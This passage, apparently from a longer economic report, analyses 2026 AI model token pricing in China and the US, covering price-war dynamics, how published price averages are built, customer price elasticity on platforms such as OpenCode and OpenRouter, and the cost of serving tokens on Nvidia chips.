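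The pattern does support them in OpenAI's case. Luna was V4-Flash's closest US match in ability, yet in July it cost 21 times as much for output. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, but cut the price of the more capable Terra, which had fewer cheap rivals, by only 20 per cent. Lower running costs alone would probably have reduced the two prices more evenly. Before the cut, Luna was also well inside what developers were by then calling a DeepSeek "death zone", the area on a chart of price and ability where a model costs more than V4-Flash without being better.

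Other causes are possible, though. OpenAI had made an 80 per cent cut before, to o3 in 2025, and US companies compete with each other as well as with China. OpenAI also lowered its price again when it had less need to. V4-Flash had cost more than Luna at peak hours since 17 August, but in September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at half Luna's input price and less than half its output price. Competition may still have been the reason, because Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek all had new cheap models by then, or GPT-6 Luna may be cheaper to run.

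The evidence is weaker for Google and Anthropic. Introductory discounts are common at product launches, and Google's cheap model still costs several times as much as its Chinese rivals. Anthropic had less reason to respond because customers were still willing to pay for Claude. Liu reports that US models attracted more spending than Chinese ones on the marketplace OpenRouter, where Chinese models led in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work. Chinese competition was probably the main reason for the size of the Luna cut and may have contributed to the others.

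Prices for the most expensive US models have moved both up and down. The output price of OpenAI's most expensive general model rose from $20 in August (GPT-5.6 Sol) to $50 in September (GPT-6 Astra), although Astra may be an additional tier rather than a replacement. Anthropic cut its flagship's output price from $50 to $40 in November.

### What the averages measure

Two widely quoted averages suggest that Chinese prices have risen a great deal. In the first, published on 23 October, CAICT put the "normalised" average price for Chinese models at 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 and 13.46 yuan in January to August 2026, an increase of 98 per cent. 科学网's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026) explains that normalising converts each company's way of charging to a common basis so that prices can be compared.

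The other average comes from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which collected official prices from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the average input price rose 48 per cent, from 3.3 to 4.9 yuan, and the average output price rose 80 per cent, from 12.2 to 21.9 yuan. DeepSeek's August increase and Kimi K3 both came after this period.

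News reports on CAICT's figure do not give its formula. CAICT may weight input and output equally, since its figure of 13.46 yuan is almost the same as the midpoint between Morgan Stanley's input and output averages, 13.4 yuan. This may be a coincidence, because the periods and probably the models differ. If CAICT does use equal weights, its average is much higher than what customers typically pay, because most applications use far more input than output. Equal weights would put Qwen3.8-Flash at 1.75 yuan, nearly four times its blended price of 0.46 yuan for the middle mix.

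CAICT also gives an average of 117.8 yuan for foreign models, almost nine times the Chinese figure. This average covers "typical" models released in 2026 and depends heavily on which ones are included. With equal weights, GPT-5.6 Luna would come to about 5 yuan after its price cut, GPT-5.6 Sol to 82 and Claude Fable 5 to 204. The average therefore suggests that the sample is mainly expensive models. It is a poor guide to the gap between cheap Chinese and cheap US models, which had almost closed by September.

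#### How an average can rise while prices fall

A more basic problem is that the average covers different models over time. Suppose a market has a cheap model and a mid-range one. A year later, both are 25 per cent cheaper, but one company has added a flagship.

| Output price, yuan per million tokens | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 4 | 3 |
| Mid-range model | 12 | 9 |
| New flagship | – | 60 |
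| Unweighted average | 8 | 24 |

The unweighted average has tripled, although every customer who stayed with the same model pays less. Weighting the prices by use gives a different result. If the cheap model had 90 per cent of the tokens in the first year and the mid-range model 10 per cent, customers paid 4.8 yuan on average. If the flagship then takes 2 per cent of the tokens, all from the cheap model, the average falls slightly to 4.74 yuan. If the flagship takes 10 per cent instead, the average rises to 9.3 yuan. So a weighted average can also rise without any price increase, when customers switch to a better model.

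Moonshot's Kimi K3 alone could raise Morgan Stanley's next average. If the bank counts one model per company, and Moonshot's output price went from about 27 yuan to 100, the average would rise from 21.9 to 31 yuan even if the other seven companies kept their prices the same.

CAICT's own data show that the 98 per cent increase compares two largely different sets of products. By August, 95.7 per cent of the models it monitored could handle at least 200,000 tokens at a time, up from less than 20 per cent at the end of 2025. Average output speed had risen from 38 tokens per second in 2025 to 78. The wait for the first token had also grown, from 0.78 seconds to 1.26, which CAICT attributes partly to larger models and longer texts.

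New flagships are not the whole explanation, however. Prices within individual product lines also rose:

- DeepSeek's flash model charged 2 yuan for output until August. Its successor charges 4 yuan off-peak and 8 at peak hours.
- Alibaba's flash model charged 1.5 yuan for output on short requests in mid-2025. Qwen3.8-Flash charges 2.7.
- Moonshot's flagship became almost four times as expensive in July, then a third cheaper in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

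The newer models are better, so these comparisons still overstate the price increase for a given level of ability. DeepSeek says that V4.1 Flash outperforms V4-Pro, whose output cost 6 yuan at its cheapest. V4.1 Flash output costs a third less than that off-peak and a third more at peak hours. By this measure, the price of a given level of ability has been roughly flat since the spring, in contrast to the doubling in CAICT's average and the collapse in prices in 2024.

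### Is the price war over?

In June the common view was that the price war was getting worse. Bank of America analysts told clients that competition was intense and that Chinese models differed little in ability, according to Jiang. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that low token prices would probably become normal as AI became a utility like water or electricity. Bloomberg still described an "intensifying price battle" in September, after DeepSeek's price cut, but it was referring to competition between Chinese and US models.

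By autumn, others had declared the price war over. 凤凰网's *一天烧掉500万亿词元，价格还涨了近一倍* (2026) did so based on CAICT's average. As quoted in 每日经济新闻's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026), CAICT said only that prices had risen clearly after two years of price war, and did not rule out the war resuming. Morgan Stanley had argued in August that Chinese companies were starting to compete on ability instead of price, because a company that sells too cheaply cannot pay for its next model. The broker Zheshang Securities thought that DeepSeek's price increase had ended fears of endless price-cutting and raised the value of Chinese AI companies. Both firms write for investors, who benefit from higher prices.

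A third view is that the market has split into a cheap tier and an expensive one. In June, 新田 and 田邉 (2026), analysts at the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, described this as a worldwide split in *エージェント化が迫る AI コストの二極化*. They wrote that free and cheap chat services remained, but companies increasingly charged by use or sold more expensive plans for their strongest models and for agents. Orient Securities applied the idea to China in October, arguing that interchangeable general models were getting cheaper while providers could charge a premium for models capable of complex reasoning.

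#### August and September

Chinese providers kept competing on price after DeepSeek's increase, which had been the best evidence that the price war was over. Rather than use the opportunity to charge more, Alibaba and Zhipu launched flash models at about a third of DeepSeek's peak price. Alibaba cut its prices again the next day, and DeepSeek lowered its own two weeks later.

Prices did not return to their July level. For the middle mix, V4-Flash had cost 4.16 yuan in July. After Alibaba's cut, Qwen3.8-Flash cost 5.1 yuan, 23 per cent more, and GLM-5.3-Flash cost 6.24 yuan at its list price. Of the developers' own prices, only Zhipu's two-week promotion, at 3.12 yuan, was lower than V4-Flash's had been. The developers were competing hard, but starting from higher prices than in the spring. Customers willing to use another company's servers could still find a lower price, as StreamLake later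 sold GLM-5.3-Flash for about 2.9 yuan for the same mix.

In August, DeepSeek multiplied the output prices of V4-Flash and its flagship by the same factors, 2.25 off-peak and 4.5 at peak hours. This does not fit very well with the idea of a two-tier market, in which cheap models become interchangeable and providers can charge more only for their best ones. In such a market, V4-Flash's price should have risen by less than the flagship's.

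#### October and November

In October prices fell in both tiers. MiniMax released M3.1-Flash on 19 October at half the price of M3, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro four days later at a third less than K3, although the cost of a completed task did not fall. Alibaba cut prices with Qwen4-Max in November. Moonshot's flagship cost about 50 times as much for output as DeepSeek V4-Flash in July, while K3.1 Pro cost about 25 times as much as Qwen3.8-Flash by late October. The gap between cheap and expensive Chinese models is still large, as Orient Securities argued, but it narrowed during the autumn, and even the companies with the strongest models were cutting prices.

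Chinese AI companies took part in the November shopping festival, Double 11, for the first time, but offered hardly any discounts when the sales began in late October, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness* (2026). The online retailer JD.com cut the price of a monthly plan for coding with Zhipu's models from 118 to 115 yuan, or 2.5 per cent. Alibaba's shopping site Tmall charged 116.9 yuan and offered no special vouchers for tokens. In June, by contrast, Alibaba had halved the price of its newest flagship model for the 618 festival.

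However, this is weak evidence about API prices, because the shops mainly sold plans for individuals, while businesses that buy millions of tokens a day normally get them from a cloud provider. Zhipu's shop on Tmall had sold about 300 items and MiniMax's just over 100. With so few buyers, a discount would have brought in little business even during a price war. The companies seem to have joined mainly to get consumers used to the idea of buying tokens.

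The price war has therefore continued in a different form. In 2024 and in the spring of 2026, companies mostly cut the prices of models already on sale, and rivals could copy these cuts within hours. Since September, the larger reductions have come with new models: V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Luna, M3.1-Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max. To match such a price without losing money, a rival may first need to develop a more efficient model, which takes months. Alibaba's overnight cut to the price of Qwen3.8-Flash, which was already on sale, was more like the cuts of 2024.

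## How customers responded to price changes

Customers can respond to a price cut by using more AI overall or by moving work to another provider. The evidence for switching is much stronger. Developers on coding platforms move between models within days, though often because a rival is better or free. It is harder to tell whether lower prices raise total use, because use has grown quickly even in months when average prices rose.

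### Market elasticity and seller elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in price. At −0.5, a 10 per cent price increase reduces use by about 5 per cent. At −1, the fall in use cancels out the higher price, so total spending stays the same. A price increase raises spending if the elasticity is between −1 and 0, and lowers it if the elasticity is below −1.

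Market elasticity measures how total use responds when all sellers change their prices together. Seller elasticity measures how use of one seller's model responds when only that seller changes its price. It is normally further from zero because it also counts customers who move to a rival. Suppose customers use 100 trillion tokens a day, 30 trillion from one company. The company doubles its price and loses 15 trillion, of which 13 trillion move to rivals and 2 trillion are no longer used at all. Use of the company's models has halved, but total use has fallen by only 2 per cent.

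For large changes, the result depends on which value counts as the starting point. An increase from 2 to 4.5 yuan is 125 per cent, but the reverse is a cut of 56 per cent. The midpoint method avoids this by dividing each change by the average of the old and new values:

elasticity = (change in use ÷ average use) ÷ (change in price ÷ average price)

### DeepSeek's price increase in August

DeepSeek more than doubled V4-Flash's output price on 17 August, and use of the model on the coding platform OpenCode fell by half. 晚点LatePost concluded that demand was elastic (sensitive to price), especially for flash models. It reports that before the increase, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng had said in a leaked recording that demand for intelligence had no elasticity.

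DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Flash without changing the model, so the increase resembles a natural experiment. The midpoint method measures a change against the average of the old and new values, so a fall by half counts as 67 per cent. The implied elasticity depends on which price is used. The last row of the table shows the bill for the mostly cached mix from the earlier price comparison.

| V4-Flash | Before, yuan | Off-peak, yuan | Elasticity, off-peak | Peak, yuan | Elasticity, peak |
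|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 9 | −0.5 |
| Fresh input | 1 | 1.5 | −1.7 | 3 | −0.7 |
| Cache hit | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Bill for a mostly cached mix | 0.60 | 1.24 | −0.95 | 2.48 | −0.5 |

The bill is the best measure of the price change because customers pay for all three kinds of token. A mostly cached mix of tokens suits OpenCode, where 92 per cent of the input to one Alibaba model came from the cache, according to OpenCode's *Qwen3.7 Plus* (2026). With that mix, the implied elasticity is about −0.95 for off-peak use and −0.5 for peak use.

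With a price elasticity of −0.95, DeepSeek would have earned about as much from these customers as before while processing half as many tokens, which would help a company short of chips. At peak hours, its revenue from them would have doubled.

Liang's claim is consistent with the fall on OpenCode. Liang was talking about how overall demand for AI responds to price, whereas the fall concerns one seller on a platform with many alternatives. A developer who left V4-Flash could do the same work with another model.

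### Free tokens and a free rival

The fall is weak evidence even of seller elasticity, because much of the use on OpenCode was free. According to TechNode, V4-Flash processed 8 trillion tokens there on 1 August, 5 trillion from free trials and 3 trillion from paying developers. If these figures were similar in mid-August, a fall by half removed 4 trillion tokens a day. Paid use could account for at most 3 trillion of that, so at least a quarter of the fall was in free use, where a higher price had no direct effect.

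OpenCode may have cut the free quota because the model had become more expensive to provide. It also reportedly halved the V4-Flash allowance on its $10 monthly plan, from $60 to $30 of use, within hours of DeepSeek's announcement. At the new off-peak prices, the smaller allowance bought about a quarter as many tokens as before. Subscribers who reached the limit had to stop using the model or pay extra.

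Zhipu also began offering a rival model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for free on 20 August, three days after the price increase. It appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode under the name Ox Alpha, with up to 100 trillion free tokens a day for a week, according to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. 凤凰网 reports that it topped OpenRouter's ranking on its first day. LatePost published its figure on the night of Zhipu's official launch, 26 August, so the model had been available for free for seven of the ten days since the increase.

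DeepSeek also competed with its own models by releasing an experimental version of V4-Flash that could read images. OpenCode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* (2026) shows that this version processed up to half a trillion tokens a day on OpenCode from 21 August.

The chip shortage, by contrast, may have made customers' response to the price increase look smaller than it was. In early August, some customers could not use V4-Flash as much as they wanted even at the old price, so the fall in use was measured from a level below actual demand.

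DeepSeek's use did not recover after Zhipu's free trial ended, which supports the view that price affected use. According to OpenCode, DeepSeek's models processed 4.8 trillion tokens on its platform on 31 August and 3.7 trillion on 9 September. However, developers looking for a cheaper model could still get GLM-5.3-Flash at half price until about 9 September, and OpenCode may have kept its tighter limits.

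During Zhipu's free trial, Ox Alpha processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day across several platforms. OpenCode's *Model Data* (2026) shows that GLM-5.3-Flash processed 0.6 trillion tokens on OpenCode on 10 September. OpenCode was only one of those platforms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Zhipu also lost most of the use it gained from the trial when it began charging, even at less than 1 yuan per million input tokens.

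The US company Meta may have gained more from the drop in DeepSeek's usage than the other Chinese developers LatePost expected to benefit. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor processed 5.9 trillion tokens on OpenCode that day, ten times as many as Zhipu's model.

The price increase probably drove some developers away, but the estimate of −0.95 likely overstates the effect. Free quotas, tighter limits and a free rival also reduced use, and only the earlier shortage would make the estimate understate the effect.

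### DeepSeek's recovery in September

Use of DeepSeek's models rebounded when it replaced V4-Flash with V4.1 Flash on 10 September, rising from 3.7 trillion tokens on 9 September to 11 trillion a week later. The off-peak bill for the mostly cached mix fell by 36 per cent, to 0.80 yuan, so the same midpoint calculation gives an elasticity of about −2.3.

Price alone probably does not explain why the response was more than twice as strong as the one in August. V4.1 Flash was also a better model, and it attracted more use than V4-Flash had on 1 August even though the bill was still a third higher than in July.

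Total use of OpenCode rose during this episode, from 16 trillion tokens a day on 10 September to 21 trillion on 17 September. DeepSeek's volume rose from 6.6 trillion to 12 trillion, while use of all other developers' models barely changed, at around 9 trillion. DeepSeek therefore clearly did not gain mainly at the expense of rivals on the platform. The number of users rose by only 4 per cent, so most of the growth came from people who used more tokens each, although some of them may have moved work from other coding tools.

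DeepSeek's use on OpenCode halved again without a price change, from 12 trillion tokens on Thursday 17 September to 5.9 trillion on Thursday 1 October. China's National Day holiday, which began on 1 October, explains little of the fall, because OpenCode's total use was higher than two weeks earlier. Over the same fortnight, use of the models that OpenCode groups as "Other" rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, and one or more of them may have been new or free. Since DeepSeek's use can halve at constant prices, the August fall alone is not enough to measure how sensitive customers are to price.

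### Estimates from router data

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of price by using OpenRouter data to compare companies that host the same open-weight model. Differences in model quality therefore cannot explain why one host gets more use than another. The data included 32,539 observations, each covering the use of one model through one host on one day.

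Comparing use and prices across all models on the same day gave an elasticity of −0.55. This is biased towards zero, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. Comparing use and prices only within the same model gave −1.08. Also accounting for lasting differences between hosts and each model's day-to-day changes gave −1.11, with an error range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5.

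Customers can switch hosts and keep using the same model, so market elasticity should be much closer to zero than −1.11. The economists therefore argue against the Jevons paradox, at least in the short run. The paradox is the idea that total consumption of a resource rises when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. For AI, it would require a market elasticity more negative than −1. They add that companies may take months to find new uses for cheaper models, so the long-run response could be larger.

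Part of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host automatically, partly by price, unless the customer picks one. Switching from a DeepSeek model to a Zhipu one takes more effort, because a developer has to check that the new model does the job. The elasticity should therefore be closer to zero between different models than between hosts of the same model. The OpenCode estimate of −0.95 is nearly as large as the estimate for hosts, which is another reason to suspect that free tokens inflated it.

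The same study found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, its use replaced that of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost one for one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheaper and less capable, seemed to add to total use that month without visibly reducing use of other models. So a cheap new model can expand the market, as V4.1 Flash seems to have done on OpenCode.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that total demand responds little to price. According to the study, companies will pay high prices for critical work, while hobbyists and automated developer pipelines are very sensitive to cost. There was some evidence that people consumed more tokens overall when models were very cheap and fast, because they used them for many more tasks. Liang's claim may therefore fit flagship models better than flash models.

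### Shares of tokens and spending

Vercel, a US company that hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway through which its customers call models from many developers. Its monthly reports show that use can grow quickly regardless of what happens to prices. Changes are relative to the previous month.

| 2026 | Tokens | Spending | Average price per token | DeepSeek's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
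| May | +20% | +43% | almost +20% | 17% |
| June | +29% | +27% | flat | 22.6% |
| July | +59% | +37% | −13.6% | about 25% |

The May figures come from Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), the June figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures from Charles's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

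Neither the May nor the July figures give a real price elasticity, because use was growing quickly for other reasons. Taken alone, July would imply an elasticity of about −3, and May would imply +1, meaning that customers used more because prices had risen. Customers' choices also partly caused the lower average price in July, since Charles attributes it to companies moving work to cheaper models.

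DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May, after the company released its V4 models and cut their prices. By September it was 58 per cent on Vercel's gateway, but DeepSeek received only 6.6 per cent of the spending, so customers paid about a twentieth as much per token for its models as for everyone else's. DeepSeek's token share had more than doubled since July even though V4.1 Flash cost more than V4-Flash had then, so price cannot explain that growth.

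Chinese developers have gained a similar position on OpenRouter, where they accounted for more than half of use by June, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), a report by Sacra, which researches private companies. Sacra puts their share in mid-2025 at about 2 per cent, which looks too low because Demirer and colleagues show DeepSeek alone peaking at 20 per cent around then. The growth is still large, but it probably started from a higher level.

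Spending data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, suggest that large US customers kept some of the savings from lower prices. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price US businesses paid fell 41 per cent from its March peak, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Part of this fall probably came from customers switching to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. The top 1 per cent of spenders reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. With a market elasticity beyond −1, lower prices would have raised their spending.

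These companies may also have been limiting their AI budgets. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes businesses that responded to rising bills by restricting use and looking for cheaper models, including Chinese ones.

### Customers who paid more for Kimi K3

Moonshot's growth shows that many customers will pay more for a better model. In July, it launched Kimi K3 at nearly four times the output price of its predecessor. Moonshot's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, and Sacra (2026) estimates that it reached about $1 billion in August. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Curry's *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (2026).

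Revenue more than tripled, but token use may have grown much less. If every API customer had switched to Kimi K3 and used as many tokens as before, the higher price alone would have nearly quadrupled API revenue. The revenue total also includes subscriptions.

Moonshot raised the price and improved the product at the same time, so Kimi K3's results do not show how customers respond when the same model becomes more expensive. Enough customers thought the improvement was worth paying for. DeepSeek's August increase offered V4-Flash customers no such improvement, which may be why DeepSeek lost usage while Moonshot gained revenue.

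Much of Moonshot's growth also came from abroad. Its overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February, and more than 70 per cent of new users after the Kimi K3 launch were outside China, according to Sacra. Those customers' main alternatives included Claude and GPT models that cost more, so Kimi K3 could look cheap to them although its price was high for China.

### Use of Qwen3.8-Flash

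Alibaba's overnight price cut is a poor test of how customers respond to price changes, because there was no normal period of use at the launch price to compare against. Any growth in use after 27 August would reflect both the cut and the growth that follows most launches.

Low prices have not made Qwen3.8-Flash popular on OpenCode. In the week to 4 November, it was not among the platform's 18 most used models. The eighteenth processed 394 billion tokens, so Qwen3.8-Flash had at most about 0.2 per cent of the total. GLM-5.3-Flash, which costs almost the same, processed 5.9 trillion tokens, at least about 15 times as many as Qwen3.8-Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 130 trillion.

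Part of the gap with Zhipu may come from the free trial, which introduced many developers to GLM-5.3-Flash before it went on sale. DeepSeek's much larger lead is consistent with its low price for cached input. Alibaba's more expensive models are also little used there. Qwen3.7-Plus had 0.3 per cent of tokens in the summer, and the flagship had 0.1 per cent, according to OpenCode's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026).

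These shares are weak evidence of Alibaba's total sales. The company sells Qwen3.8-Flash mainly through its own cloud and uses it in its office assistant, and neither kind of use would appear on OpenCode.

### Which customers the data cover

The public data come mostly from developers who can switch models easily. OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, and its user base is unusually young and start-up oriented, according to Demirer and colleagues. Programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies, and a buyer can change models by editing one string of text, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) explains.

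OpenCode's users also switch readily between models. About 73 per cent of those who use V4.1 Flash one week use it again the next, compared with 62 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash. Some of the others may not be coding that week, but a seller can lose a large share of its users within days.

Established companies seem to switch models less often. Demirer and colleagues also found that about half of the customers they studied on Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of those that used several used one for more than 90 per cent of their work. The economists think these companies were mainly trying out the other models.

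These sources largely omit Chinese businesses that buy models through a cloud contract. Many pay negotiated prices and may have to retest internal systems connected to a model before replacing it. Alibaba's cut of 0.2 yuan per million input tokens would save a company that processes a billion fresh input tokens a month only 200 yuan, less than the cost of a few hours of an engineer's time. Such a customer would be much less likely than a developer on OpenCode to change supplier over a small price difference.

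## What it costs to serve a token

On Nvidia's newest chips, a large operator could probably serve Qwen3.8-Flash for less than half of Alibaba's list price. On older chips, the price might barely cover the cost of long agent sessions, where most of the input comes from the cache. These estimates rely on outside tests of the open-weight version, so Alibaba's own costs may be quite different.

### What determines the cost

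The basic formula is simple:

cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

A server that costs $20 an hour and handles 100 million tokens in that time costs $0.20 per million tokens. The number of tokens it can handle is harder to estimate than its hourly cost.

Most of the arithmetic in serving a token depends on the number of active parameters. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash has 6 billion active parameters, so it needs about 12 billion operations per token, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion and needs about 208 billion.

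The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up, because all of them have to be available in case the next token needs different ones. According to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, the 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is 172.78 GiB, or about 185 GB. Two of Nvidia's older H100 chips, with 80 GB each, could not hold it.

The KV caches of customers' conversations take up much of the remaining memory. A smaller cache lets a chip handle more conversations at once.

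Running more conversations at once makes each token cheaper but slower. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, measured this trade-off in *Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on B300*. One B300, among Nvidia's newest chips, handled 72,091 tokens per second when each user received 100 tokens per second, and 47,295 when each user received 150. Answers that were 50 per cent faster therefore cost about 50 per cent more per token.

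Idle time also raises the cost, because the owner pays for a chip even when it sits unused. A chip that is busy for 12 hours a day costs twice as much per token as one that is busy for 24. The Decoder reported that in early 2025 DeepSeek moved chips to research and training at night, when fewer customers needed them.

The hourly cost of a chip depends on who is paying. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B — B300 vs H200 Performance per Dollar* puts a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a very large company that owns its data centres. Runpod rents one out for $8.99 an hour.

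### A test of Kimi K3

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes a test in which Openzeka, an Nvidia hardware distributor, ran Kimi K3 on a server with eight B300s. The server processed 4.05 million input tokens and 4.05 million output tokens an hour. At Runpod's rate, it costs $71.92 an hour, or about $17.80 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens together.

Moonshot's real cost of serving K3 is probably far lower than the test suggests. The test's cost is close to Moonshot's list price of $18 for the same tokens, which would leave almost no profit, but it falls to $4.46 at the large owner's rate of $2.26 per chip.

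A single server is also an inefficient way to run a model as large as K3. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 TB at 8 bits each, but eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, so Openzeka probably used a more compressed version. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would fill 60 per cent of the memory and leave limited room for customers' KV caches. A large operator can spread one copy of the model over dozens of chips, which leaves more memory on each chip for KV caches.

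According to DeepSeek's figures from February 2025, its service processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in one day. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800s, an older chip. That day's hardware cost was $87,072, or $2 per chip-hour and $16 per server-hour.

DeepSeek reported that a server processes 73,700 input tokens or generates 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the day's work would need about 95 servers for input and 131 for output, which together match the total. A million input tokens therefore cost about $0.06 and a million output tokens about $0.30. The sum, $0.36, is about a fiftieth of the figure from the K3 test.

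Model size explains only a small part of this gap, since K3 has only about three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's models of that time. DeepSeek also took 56 per cent of its input from the cache. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from DeepSeek using cheaper chips and running far more conversations at once. One of DeepSeek's servers generated 14,800 tokens per second, compared with 1,125 for Openzeka's, although Openzeka's server was also processing input.

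Early tests can also overstate costs because the software is new. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in performance on DeepSeek V4 within 26 days. A gain that large mostly reflects how poorly the software ran at first, and improvement is unlikely to continue at that rate.

### How the cheap models save computing and memory

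The main Chinese models all use a design called mixture of experts. It divides most of the parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, has 512 experts in each layer and picks ten, plus one that it always uses.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176bn | 6bn | 3% |
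| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320bn | 18bn | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552bn | 8bn for input, 16bn for output | 1–3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800bn | 104bn | 4% |

TechNode (2026) says that Chinese models activate up to about 10 per cent of their parameters, compared with 15 to 30 per cent for some US models. The US figures are outside estimates, so this is weak evidence that Chinese models are cheaper to run.

A model's price also does not depend only on its number of active parameters. GLM-5.3-Flash has three times as many as Qwen3.8-Flash, but its list price is almost the same. Zhipu may be earning less per token than Alibaba, or it may have lower costs elsewhere.

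#### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

The usual count of 125 billion parameters for Alibaba's model excludes a lookup table with another 51 billion. The table stores information about common sequences of two or three tokens. It can sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on the AI chip, and looking up an entry takes very little computing.

Alibaba also changed how the model handles long texts. In a standard model, each layer compares every new token with all the earlier ones. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three quarters of the layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size. Each of the other layers selects about 2,000 of the most relevant tokens from the whole earlier text and compares the new token only with those.

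*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares this method of picking tokens with ordinary attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier text. At a million tokens, the method made attention 7.6 times as fast when reading and 4.9 times as fast when writing. The average score on eight general benchmarks rose from 75.9 to 76.8, so the change did not seem to make the model worse. However, attention is only one part of the model's work, and the speed-up starts at around 64,000 tokens, so a customer with short requests would see little benefit.

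Another saving also applies to short requests. A small extra module predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. In Alibaba's tests, each pass produced about four tokens on average, so the parameters were fetched from memory once for several tokens instead of once for each.

Qwen3.8-Flash was also cheaper to train, at a ninth of the cost of Qwen3.7-Plus, according to 量子位. Qwen Team gives the same fraction for the main training run, compared with an earlier Qwen model that has 397 billion parameters. The new model used a third as many active parameters and a third as much training text, which together reduce the computing to a ninth. It beat the earlier model on eight of 14 benchmarks and was at most 2.6 points behind on the others. The formula for serving cost excludes training, but a provider can recover a smaller training cost with less profit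 per token.

SemiAnalysis tests suggest that the new design reduces serving costs. On a B300, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next cost $0.008 to $0.012 per million tokens, while SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.014 to $0.038 for the older model. The ranges may cover different answer speeds, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

#### GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Zhipu also combined layers that keep a running summary with layers that pick out relevant tokens. According to DoNews, Zhipu says GLM-5.3-Flash reduces attention computing by a factor of 3.01 and the KV cache by a factor of 4.44 compared with GLM-5.3. These figures are per layer. GLM-5.3-Flash has only 45 layers, about half as many as Zhipu's similarly sized GLM-4.5, so the saving for the whole model could be larger.

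DeepSeek focused on shrinking the cache. Tencent Technology's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* reports that the main cache of V4.1 Flash takes up about 890 bytes per token, a quarter of its predecessor's size. A conversation of 142,000 tokens therefore takes up 0.13 GB.

The layer sizes SemiAnalysis lists for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next imply about 12,300 bytes of cache per token if each stored number takes one byte. The same conversation would take up 1.7 GB, nearly 14 times as much. This may be one reason Alibaba charges five times as much for a cache hit as DeepSeek does off-peak. Zhipu, which charges even more for a hit, says GLM-5.3-Flash still uses slightly more cache per layer than DeepSeek's older V4-Flash.

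### An estimate for Qwen3.8-Flash

The best public evidence comes from a benchmark that replays traffic from real coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describes 393 recorded sessions, in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. More than 95 per cent of the input came from the cache (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

At 72,091 tokens per second, a B300 handles about 260 million tokens an hour. At $2.26 an hour, that works out to $0.009 per million tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable to Alibaba's output price of about $0.40 per million, because nearly all of the tokens in the test were cached input. About 13 agents ran at once, each receiving about 100 tokens per second, so output can account for only about 1,300 of the 72,091 tokens per second.

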